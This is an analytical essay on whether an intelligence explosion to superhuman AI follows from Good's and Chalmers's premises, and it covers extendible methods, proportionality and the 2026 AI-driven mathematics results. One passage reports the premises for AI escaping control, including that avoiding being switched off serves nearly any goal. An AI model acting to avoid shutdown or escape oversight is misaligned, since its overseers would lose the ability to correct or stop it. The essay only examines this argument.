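# Is an intelligence explosion beyond human level self-evident? The premises behind the conclusion that AI will become superhuman

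## The claim, and which steps of the argument are true by definition

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. For decades the idea appeared mainly in science fiction, popular books and internet forums, but philosophers, economists and AI companies now discuss it seriously. Many people who have considered it think it is close to self-evident that once somebody builds a machine as intelligent as a person, machines far more intelligent than any person will soon follow.

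The intuition is that although humans are the most intelligent animals on Earth, there is no evident reason why they should be the most intelligent things possible. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an essay from a research group that works to prevent large-scale suffering, illustrates this with an imagined scale of intelligence that puts rats at 100, chimpanzees at 350, the average human at 500 and Einstein at 750, and has no top. Seen this way, the essay says, "suddenly it becomes obvious" that humans are not at the peak. Evolution selected for leaving descendants rather than for intelligence as such, and it was constrained by the energy brains need and the size of head that can pass through a birth canal. It would be an odd coincidence if it had still found the best possible way to arrange matter into a mind. The essay compares intelligence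 with speed, noting that a peregrine falcon reaches 240 miles an hour and a modern rocket more than 36,000.

This is a persuasive argument that intelligence above the human level is possible. But the numbers on the scale are invented, and even accurate ones would establish only that higher levels exist, not how hard they are to reach from ours or how long that would take. Falcons were never near the speed limit for flying objects, yet people couldn't fly faster than a diving falcon until the twentieth century.

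Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine of this kind could come up with designs for machines superior to itself. Good concluded that this would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind, which would make the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, still the standard philosophical analysis, starts from Good's paragraph. According to a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

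In a long 2013 study of the returns on reinvested intelligence, Yudkowsky remarked that many people had since questioned Good's "unquestionably". Good's choice of word is understandable, because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers every intellectual activity, so such a machine designs machines better than people do by definition. But an explosion requires more than one machine that is good at design. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, points out that Good tacitly assumed iteration, in which the first AI creates a second, the second a third, and so on up.

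Even an endless series of improvements need not produce an intelligence explosion. Suppose, using figures from Chalmers, that one machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, that the successor manages a gain of only 5%, the next one 2.5%, and so on forever. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none is ever more than 22% more intelligent than the first.

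### Intelligence, models and compute

Saying that a system is 10% more intelligent requires a measure of intelligence, and Good did not give one. The usual working definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which the Center on Long-Term Risk takes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Chalmers stipulates that only behaviour counts, because a system that produces superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it understands anything or is conscious. The argument therefore does not depend on whether machines can really think.

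Human-level AI is AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Superhuman AI is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence is AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (Chalmers calls these AI, AI+ and AI++.) All three terms refer to general intelligence. A system can be superhuman in one domain and mediocre elsewhere, as chess programs have been for decades. Such domains are no longer small. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists among the feats of recent systems a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it, can blow up in finite time. It also lists the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A system that settles questions no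 mathematician could settle is superhuman in some part of mathematics, but this doesn't show whether it is on the way to being superhuman AI.

Good wrote before anything like today's AI existed, and his phrase "the design of machines" fits it a little awkwardly. A present-day AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, or weight, which is a number. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers produce them. They first gather and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake to make that mistake less likely. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that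 isn't specialized for any task. In post-training, they refine the model, partly with selected examples and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a right answer in mathematics or code that runs.

Using the finished model is called inference. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This lets them solve harder problems but takes more computation per answer. Developers also give models software that supplies memory, a web browser and other tools, so that the model can pursue a goal over many steps. A model set up this way is called an agent, and this is the kind of system that could do research.

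Compute is the computing hardware in use, mostly specialised chips. Training compute is used to pre-train a model, which for a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Inference compute runs the model afterwards. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, most of which nobody would risk a full training run on without testing them first. Better algorithms achieve the same performance with fewer calculations, so researchers use the term "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to ten.

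Good's definition implies that a machine that surpassed everyone intellectually could design a better machine, but not that it could make one. The intellectual part of making a modern model is choosing the data, devising the training procedure and deciding which experiments to run. The rest is chips drawing electricity for months. Good's machine would, by definition, have better ideas about what to train and how, but it would not necessarily have the chips.

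### Explosion, speed and singularity

The process Good described is now usually called recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI helps to make the next AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring about catastrophe, describes a loop that can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. The name recursive self-improvement misleadingly suggests a lone program rewriting its own code. Forethought uses the term even for loops in which humans still do nearly all the work, and for loops that speed progress up only a little or fizzle out. On that usage, which is the sensible one, an explosion might come from the loop, but the loop's existence is no evidence of one.

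Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, an idea he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computer designers double processor speed every two years, and that the designers are human-level AI systems running on those processors. After two years they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, even if no system were more intelligent than the one before it. An intelligence explosion could also happen without any increase in speed, if each generation were more intelligent than the last and took just as long to build its successor. The two are therefore logically independent, although they would work well together.

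A mathematical singularity is stricter still, since it requires a quantity that would reach infinity at a finite date. Exponential growth never does this, because a number that doubles every year is still finite in every year. The growth rate itself has to keep rising. In the simplest model that Forethought examines, capability A improves at the rate dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a constant and p expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is 2, doubling the capability quadruples the rate of improvement, and the solution starting from A₀ is A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1/(kA₀). This is called singular growth, and it occurs for any p above 1, though the date differs.

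Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Chalmers observes that the laws of physics forbid it, and Forethought treats the date at which the model reaches infinity as a sign that the model must break down before then. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the most sustained philosophical attack on the idea, cites a well-known 1960 paper as a cautionary example. That paper fitted singular growth to the human population, which was then rising faster and faster, and found that it would become infinite by 2026. The curve fit a long stretch of history but did not predict how the growth would end.

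An intelligence explosion, then, requires neither a speed explosion nor singular growth. Refuting the infinity does not refute Good.

### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. In the terms used above it runs:

1. There will be human-level AI (before long, absent defeaters).
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be superhuman AI (soon after, absent defeaters).
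3. If there is superhuman AI, there will be superintelligence (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. So there will be superintelligence (before too long, absent defeaters).

Chalmers calls the premises equivalence, extension and amplification. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which are far longer timescales than most believers in an explosion would choose. A defeater is anything that stops systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones, such as disaster, unwillingness or prevention. He doesn't count everything that would prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivially true.

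Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with the possibility of simulating a brain on a computer and the fact that blind evolution produced human intelligence. The extension premise rests on the idea of an extendible method, a way of producing AI that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Chalmers argues that if human-level AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon be able to extend the method, and extending it will yield superhuman AI. Both steps follow from the definition, so the only open question is whether the method will be extendible.

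This argument has a small gap. Human-level AI is as intelligent as the *average* person, but superhuman AI must be more intelligent than the most intelligent person who exists. A method that yields somewhat more intelligent systems might get from average to gifted and then stop. For the argument to work, "extendible" has to mean extendible across the entire human range, and whether a method extends that far is an empirical question.

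The explosion itself depends on the amplification premise, which Chalmers supports with a mathematical induction. AI₁ is the first superhuman AI, AI₀ is its maker, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. One system is *clearly* more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. AI₂ is any AI that AI₁ makes and that is clearly more intelligent than AI₁, and later systems are defined the same way, with AIₙ as the nth. Only some steps of the induction are true by definition.

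| Step | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| If there is superhuman AI, there is an AI₁ | Definitional | AI₁ is the label for the first one |
| AIₙ comes from AIₙ₋₁ and surpasses it | Definitional | Nothing else earns the label AIₙ |
| Absent defeaters, AIₙ uses its capacity to create intelligent systems | Definitional | A defeater is whatever stops a system from doing so |
| A system clearly more intelligent than its maker can build something clearly more intelligent than anything its maker could build | Substantive | It links intelligence to skill at design, and no definition does that |
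| An unending line of such systems reaches superintelligence | Arithmetic, on a suitable measure | Enough equal steps cover any distance |

The substantive step is a form of what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Given this thesis, the rest of the argument follows. AI₀ built AI₁, so the best system AI₀ can build is at least as intelligent as AI₁. AI₁ is clearly more intelligent than AI₀, so by the thesis it can build a system, AI₂, that is clearly more intelligent than AI₀'s best, and hence clearly more intelligent than AI₁ itself. The same reasoning yields AI₃. Without the thesis, the argument doesn't go through. The series of shrinking gains, 10%, 5%, 2.5%, is a case where the thesis fails.

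Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold within one class of systems that we can build, over a limited number of generations. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it from human level takes seven generations when each doubles the intelligence of the last, and 49 when each adds 10%. The objection that improvement must stop eventually therefore does not refute the thesis.

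A weakness of the arithmetical step is that it depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. For instance, if each doubling of some ability counts as one point, a hundredfold rise comes to fewer than seven points. The argument is interesting only if large numbers on its measure correspond to what people would recognise as large differences in intelligence. Nobody has such a measure for systems beyond the human range.

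At least one of the definitional steps is also open to question. AI₁ is supposed to be more intelligent than its maker. Any superhuman AI meets this condition if its maker is one person. But companies make modern models, using large research staffs and earlier models, and a system may be more intelligent than every individual on the staff but not the staff as a whole. Genewein and colleagues recognise this distinction and reserve the word "superintelligence" for systems more capable than large organisations of humans. Chalmers's wording can avoid the problem, since he also allows AI₁ to be any superhuman AI more intelligent than its creator. But then the existence of superhuman AI no longer guarantees that there is an AI₁, so this step is a forecast rather than true by definition.

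The condition "absent defeaters" can also cover major practical obstacles. Chalmers acknowledges in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater or might mean that the system never had the capacity in the first place, and he says the choice makes little difference. That is fair for a purely logical reconstruction, but the choice matters a lot to someone who wants to know what will happen. If a lack of chips counts as a defeater, the whole argument could be sound even if no successor is ever built because the necessary data centres don't exist.

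Finally, the induction does not establish how quickly the steps follow one another. The amplification premise includes the words "soon after", but the proof does not use them. To support the claim about speed, Chalmers adds a premise that superhuman systems will run on hardware much faster than brains and so will take each step more quickly than humans took theirs. Faster thinking would shorten the part of the work that consists of thinking, but not necessarily a training run that takes several months.

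Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. Take some capacity, perhaps skill at programming, such that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. If people can build systems that exceed them in this capacity, it will explode unless something prevents it. Whether other abilities, such as skill in science, persuasion or war, also explode depends on how closely they are tied to the first, so a the conclusion that they will needs a further premise. Good's original argument builds this premise into its definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses us in all intellectual activities, although whether these abilities increase together is an empirical question.

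### Four conclusions that people run together

"AI will become superhuman" can mean that some AI will surpass every human, that AI will far surpass us, that it will do so quickly, or that it will escape our control. Writers switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, even though each depends on different premises.

The most modest of these claims is that some AI will surpass every human. It needs no self-improvement loop, because human engineers could do all the work. Given human-level AI, the claim requires a method that people can improve far enough and people who keep improving it. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: building a larger version of the same kind of system, finding a new kind of system, joining many systems into a collective, and recursive improvement. Only the last is the route in Good's argument. The essay from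 the Center on Long-Term Risk likewise argues in separate sections that humans are not at peak intelligence and that the passage from human to superhuman could be rapid. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second. Thorstad comes close to that position. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and argues only against the growth that is supposed to follow.

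Vast superiority requires much more. Thorstad reports that advocates of the explosion typically have in mind systems two or three orders of magnitude beyond us, or, in Chalmers's comparison, as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse. Reaching that level through the loop requires the proportionality thesis, and research effort must also keep producing gains as the easy discoveries run out. AI could in principle also become vastly superhuman without the loop, through ordinary industrial effort, since effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold if it kept growing tenfold a year for a decade. Genewein and colleagues note that capability might grow in proportion to effective compute, or each fixed step in capability might require ten times as much compute as the one before, in which case exponential growth in compute would produce only linear growth in capability. With or without the loop, gains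 in one ability must carry over to others for the superiority to be general and not confined to AI research.

Definitions of a singularity often include speed, which is a separate claim. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers describes a singularity as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence, so a slow increase would not count as one. Thorstad shows how much the pace can vary. If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite about three days later. Growth is continuous in all three cases, but only the last resembles what most people mean by an "explosion".

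A fast rise therefore depends on premises that a slow one does not need. AI systems must do most of the work of improving AI, because otherwise human researchers would set the pace. Chips, data and the remaining human tasks must not cause long delays, and each round of the loop must be short. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, warns that even a demonstrated gain in a system's ability to improve AI, kept up over a few generations, does not imply sustained acceleration. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a growing share of AI in research does not by itself show that a sustained loop exists. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that AI going from below human level to far above it in under a year cannot be ruled out, but it acknowledges that the arguments for this "remain speculative". It reasonably adds that even ten or twenty years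 would be quick by the standards of governments.

No step of Chalmers's induction is about escape from control. Good recognized that this was a separate issue. People often leave off the second half of his famous line about the last invention, which is included in the book excerpt on Bookmate. It limits the claim to a machine "docile enough" to explain to people how they can stay in charge of it. Concluding that superhuman AI would escape requires additional premises about what such systems would aim at and what people could do about it. The Center on Long-Term Risk supplies some, namely that a system's goals will not match ours unless somebody makes them match, and that avoiding being switched off helps with nearly any goal. These premises may be true, but their truth does not depend on whether progress is fast or slow, and a system could escape without being a superintelligence.

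The word "control" can also cause confusion, because it has two meanings here. Developers control how a system is made when they can change what makes it intelligent, by varying the model's data, size and training. Control can also mean people's ability to direct or stop the finished system. The extension premise depends on the first kind of control, because a method that nobody can adjust is not extendible. The claim that AI will escape implies that people will lack the second kind. The two claims are consistent, and many people who worry about AI accept both.

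Take away everything that is true by definition, and these questions are left:

1. Can people improve the method that produces human-level AI until it yields systems beyond the whole human range?
2. Is a more intelligent system a proportionately better designer of AI?
3. How much of the work of improving AI do AI systems do?
4. How much further progress does each increase in research effort buy?
5. Do compute, data and human work hold AI research back, however good the researchers?
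6. How long does each round of improvement take, and where does growth stop?
7. Do gains in AI research carry over to other abilities?
8. Would anyone run the process, and could people control the result?

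## Whether the method that produces AI can be improved past human level

The argument that AI will surpass human intelligence requires that its makers can vary whatever produces the system's intelligence, and that some of the variations within their reach produce more of it. People often expect AI to overtake us because it is artificial, and engineers can take a machine apart and improve it, which nobody can do with a brain. But a system can be artificial without meeting these requirements. Suppose somebody scanned a brain in complete detail and ran an exact copy on a computer, with no idea how it worked. The copy would be artificial, but its owner would know no better than a parent how to make the next one more intelligent.

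Chalmers builds this premise into an argument for the step from human-level to superhuman AI:

- (i) If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will produce it.
- (ii) If an extendible method produces human-level AI, people will soon afterwards have the capacity to extend the method.
- (iii) Extending the method that produces human-level AI will yield superhuman AI.
- (iv) So, absent defeaters, if there is human-level AI, there will soon afterwards be superhuman AI.

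Premises (ii) and (iii) follow from the definition of an extendible method, so the argument depends on (i), which is a stronger claim than it looks. Anyone who calls an actual method extendible is claiming that people can find changes to it that yield more intelligent systems, that they can do so within decades, and that such changes will keep working across the whole range of human intelligence.

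Chalmers briefly argues for (i) on the grounds that every computing product so far has soon been made obsolete by a better one. This track record is some evidence, but engineers improved those products against measures they already had, such as calculations per second, and technologies do stall. Airliners, for example, cruise no faster now than in the 1960s. It is safer to look at each method separately.

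### Which methods people could extend

The standard method of producing human-level intelligence is to have children, and it isn't obvious that this method can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Chalmers writes that if people have better sex, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Genetic engineering might change this one day.

In his 2012 reply to critics, Chalmers recalls a teacher at a Berkeley discussion who suggested a parallel to Good's argument. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching, including teaching teachers, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Chalmers suspects that this argument fails partly at its first step, because we know how to train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of that training looks likely to produce a superteacher. The argument has the same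 form as Good's, yet hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. If Good's argument is better, the reason must lie in how people make AI.

Brain emulation means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. It is Chalmers's main reason for thinking that human-level AI is possible, and the method that best supports his first premise. But it is a poor candidate for an extendible method, because making an accurate emulation more accurate only makes it more like the person whose brain was the model. It therefore doesn't directly support his second premise.

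Chalmers thinks that even if emulation is not extendible, it would soon lead people to a method that is, which would be enough for his argument. Emulated brains could work on AI themselves, on fast hardware and in large groups. Researchers could also modify an emulation to see whether it became more intelligent, or use it to learn how thinking works. This argument has some merit, since nobody can pause a living brain, change one connection and run the same afternoon again. But it is a forecast about how research would go, and "soon" is doubtful because people might copy a brain perfectly and still not understand it for a long time.

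Another route to superhuman AI starts with human brains, which people might enhance with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. Chalmers stipulates that a brain with non-biological parts counts as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person could be the first superhuman AI. He expects this route to be at best a first stage, because living tissue is slow and the brain's layout may impose limits.

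That leaves direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning, and Chalmers thinks all three are probably extendible. Programmers can improve almost any program in several respects. People can improve the algorithms used in the other two methods and run them for longer. In 2010 he doubted that direct programming would be the successful route, and he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for any route. Machine learning has since advanced much further than the other methods, so premise (i) is now mostly a claim about machine learning.

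### What machine learning lets its makers change

Developers of current AI models can change the amount of compute used in training, the training data, the algorithms that adjust the model's weights, and the tasks the model is trained on afterwards. They can also let the finished model work longer on a problem. They can try each change and measure the result without a theory of why the model is intelligent. Data may run short, as a later section discusses, but developers who exhaust one option can still try the others.

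Training a model on problems with checkable answers has no built-in human ceiling. A proof checker, for example, accepts any valid proof, even one that no person could have found. By contrast, a model that learns only by predicting human writing has human performance as its target, so one might expect it to level off near the best of what people have written.

A case from August 2026 shows that someone who is not a mathematician can direct an AI to a new mathematical result. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on a single line. According to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a staff member named Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem. Sumner, who is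 not a mathematician, left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subordinate agents. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it found a new lower bound on the share of the zeros that lie on the line.

TechSpot reported that the human input was mostly encouragement, such as telling the model to "believe in itself". The Oxford mathematician James Maynard still thought that the result supplied a real new idea, which the problem had needed. Sumner could not judge the result himself. Anthropic had two of its own mathematicians study the work afterwards, while another employee and Claude translated it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

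The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thinking. Chalmers replied in 2012 that machine learning and artificial evolution could take a different route from the one human intelligence took, so their users would not need to understand themselves first. He was describing a possibility, but AI companies now routinely build systems this way, using training to set weights that nobody writes by hand or can fully explain.

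But trial and error only works if developers can tell success from failure. They can do this in mathematics and in much of programming. If they can't tell a wise decision from one that merely sounds wise, they can still change the data and the compute, but they won't know which changes to keep. Developers therefore have the most control over how AI is made where answers are easiest to check.

### Whether human level is a limit

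Somebody who accepts all this could still hold that improvement will stop at about human level. Chalmers mentions a few forms of this view and finds none very plausible.

The boldest objection is that we are already as intelligent as anything can be. Even sceptics of the explosion tend to reject it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, a critic of Chalmers, said it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible. Our ancestors built civilisation almost as soon as they could, so we are probably closer to that minimum than to any maximum.

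A subtler form of the objection is that human intelligence is at a local maximum. If possible minds are arranged in a landscape where similar minds are neighbours and height is intelligence, every small step from a hilltop leads down, even if there are higher peaks elsewhere. The human brain could well be on such a hilltop, because evolution works by small changes and may have used up all the ones that help. But a neural network running on chips is somewhere else in the landscape, so the brain's position is little evidence about whether small changes can improve the network. The objection is a real difficulty for emulation and enhancement, which start from the brain, but it has much less force against machine learning.

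The remaining possibility is that intelligence above our own can exist but people can't create it. Evolution had no intelligence and still produced us, which counts against the intuition that people can't put more into a product than they have themselves. It would also be odd if the limit on what people can build fell exactly at their own level, unless something linked the two. Learning from human writing could have linked them, but practice against a checker weakens that link.

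Chalmers adds that speed and numbers would matter even if evolution had found nearly the best way to think. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, and says it would be many levels beyond us. This is hard to reconcile with his stipulation, two years earlier, that more speed does not count as more intelligence, and the stipulation is the one to drop if we care about consequences.

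### McDermott's objection and P versus NP

McDermott published two pieces on Chalmers's argument, and his most technical objection comes from the theory of computation. The first piece, *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (McDermott, 2012), makes the general point that a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit, and that no method is extendible forever. The worry about shrinking improvements is a doubt about the proportionality thesis. Chalmers replied that he uses extendible methods only to get from human-level to superhuman AI, and for that "small finite extendibility is enough". He is right that the distance is finite, though "small" is optimistic.

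The second piece states McDermott's (2012) *Theorem (informal statement)*, according to which there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can *check* in polynomial time. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check even when it was hard to solve. If P = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, in which case McDermott's theorem would imply that no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense exist.

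In McDermott's formal version of an extendible method, each round of improvement must yield a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest classes within NP, and that size must grow from round to round. Chalmers's argument doesn't require this. Superhuman AI only has to outperform people, who can't solve all those problems quickly either. If P ≠ NP, Einstein and the average physicist had the same limitation, yet Einstein was still the better physicist. McDermott's theorem may well be correct, but it uses a much more demanding notion of improvement than premise (i) does.

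In October 2026 AI systems changed part of this picture. A standard example of a hard problem in NP is 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains it with switches. Each rule in a list names three switches and a position for each, and the rule is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time any algorithm takes to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case.

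That hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, and a day later Anthropic published its own, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The expression in the title means that for n switches the running time is 2 raised to a power that grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. If that power were the square root of n, for example, the exponent for 10,000 switches would be 100 instead of 10,000.

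The newsletter Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that this doesn't settle whether P = NP. Two raised to the square root of n still eventually outgrows every polynomial. The refutation also doesn't give anyone a faster way to solve practical problems such as scheduling trains. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters for theory because computer scientists had shown that many other problems have no fast algorithm *if* the hypothesis holds, and those results have lost their support.

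McDermott's theorem depends on whether P = NP, not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so it is formally unaffected. P versus NP is still open, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, passes on a report that prediction markets in late November put the chance of an answer before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, and calls the jump an overreaction. Neither answer would help McDermott's argument much. If P = NP, the obstacle he described disappears. If P ≠ NP, the obstacle exists, but it blocks a kind of improvement that Chalmers never needed. In the October result, for example, an AI system found an algorithm for 3-SAT that people had failed to find for 27 years, and it did not have to solve 3-SAT in polynomial time to do so.

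Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument, also from the theory of computation. Ordinary computers belong to one class of machine, and a more powerful class, so far purely theoretical, could compute things that they can't. Bringsjord argued that a system in the lower class can never create one in the higher class, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that intelligence in the everyday sense varies enormously within the lower class. If human brains belong to it, so do the brains of mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the top of that range.

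### The mathematics of 2026

The best evidence that the method can exceed human level is that it already has in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the change to May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had for the first time resolved a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the decades-old Jacobian conjecture, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and released more than 700 results at once in October.

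When Claude found its new bound in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On November 20, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than all the Lean that people have ever written.

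The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on November 21. Nobody had to read its 17 million lines, which would have been impossible in a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland used Claude Code to run another set of checks, published as Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, which appeared before the proof, Sutherland had described an AI that could prove the hypothesis as "not one I'd want to meet".

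Few people predicted this. Williams reports that Terence Tao, among the most respected living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters on the site Metaculus still expected it around 2035, though Mowshowitz cautions that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. One likely reason for these errors is that people, and models that learn from people, judge how hard a problem is for machines by how hard it is for humans, which is also the assumption behind the human-limit objection.

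By Alpöge's own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, much of the early work on the proof was human. Mathematicians long ago proved a simpler analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, and one proof of it depends on a device that is hard to reproduce with whole numbers. Alpöge led Claude in combining two quite different ideas in a toy version of the problem, then guided the work to the right full-scale setting. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude suggested the step that Alpöge found most startling, which was to chain together a certain construction an enormous number of times. Alpöge's timeline also begins with a result that OpenAI had announced on October 6. The Riemann proof is therefore evidence of what a first-rate mathematician and an AI can do together, but it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

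The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is clearer evidence on that point. According to Anthropic's note on *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with "no human input", in 14 million tokens of output, or very roughly ten million words. People then helped with the presentation. People did more at OpenAI, which asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of understanding and verifying its version. Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. According to 许, Impagliazzo called the first text they received completely unreadable, and the team rewrote it. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts". In both cases, people joined after the discovery to explain it to others.

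There are reasons to be careful about calling this superhuman. Scientific American's earlier article found that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis, so humans had failed to settle it partly because few were trying, although people mostly weren't trying because nobody had a promising idea. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, which he says is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it can be repaired, the most famous result of the year was within human reach. The whole run of results is better evidence of superhuman performance, because no mathematician has ever settled so many open questions, in such different fields, in six months. Some of that is sheer volume of work, but volume counts if what matters is what a system can do.

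So machine learning can exceed human performance in at least one demanding field, and the makers achieved this by the means described above, with far more computation and practice than any person could have. This strongly supports premise (i) in fields where a computer can check the answer, but supports it less elsewhere. Superhuman AI has to surpass us in general, and proving theorems is only one ability. Kai Williams raises the possibility of AI models that solve the toughest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making better AI. The two views are compatible, because a wedding is hard to test. A later section discusses how far gains spread from one ability to another.

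These lopsided systems complicate Chalmers's argument, in which human-level AI comes first and superhuman AI second, because a system that beats every mathematician but fails at ordinary errands doesn't fit neatly into either stage. Chalmers noted in 2010 that a system well below human level overall could start the loop if it were good enough at designing its successors, but he thought it was not obvious that any such system would exist. Such a system is more plausible now, though its likelihood depends on how closely skill at designing AI is related to the abilities machines already have.

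## Whether a more intelligent system is a better designer of AI

Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, but none of them could write a chess program. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), thinks people who argue for a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Chalmers's argument relies on the proportionality thesis to link the two.

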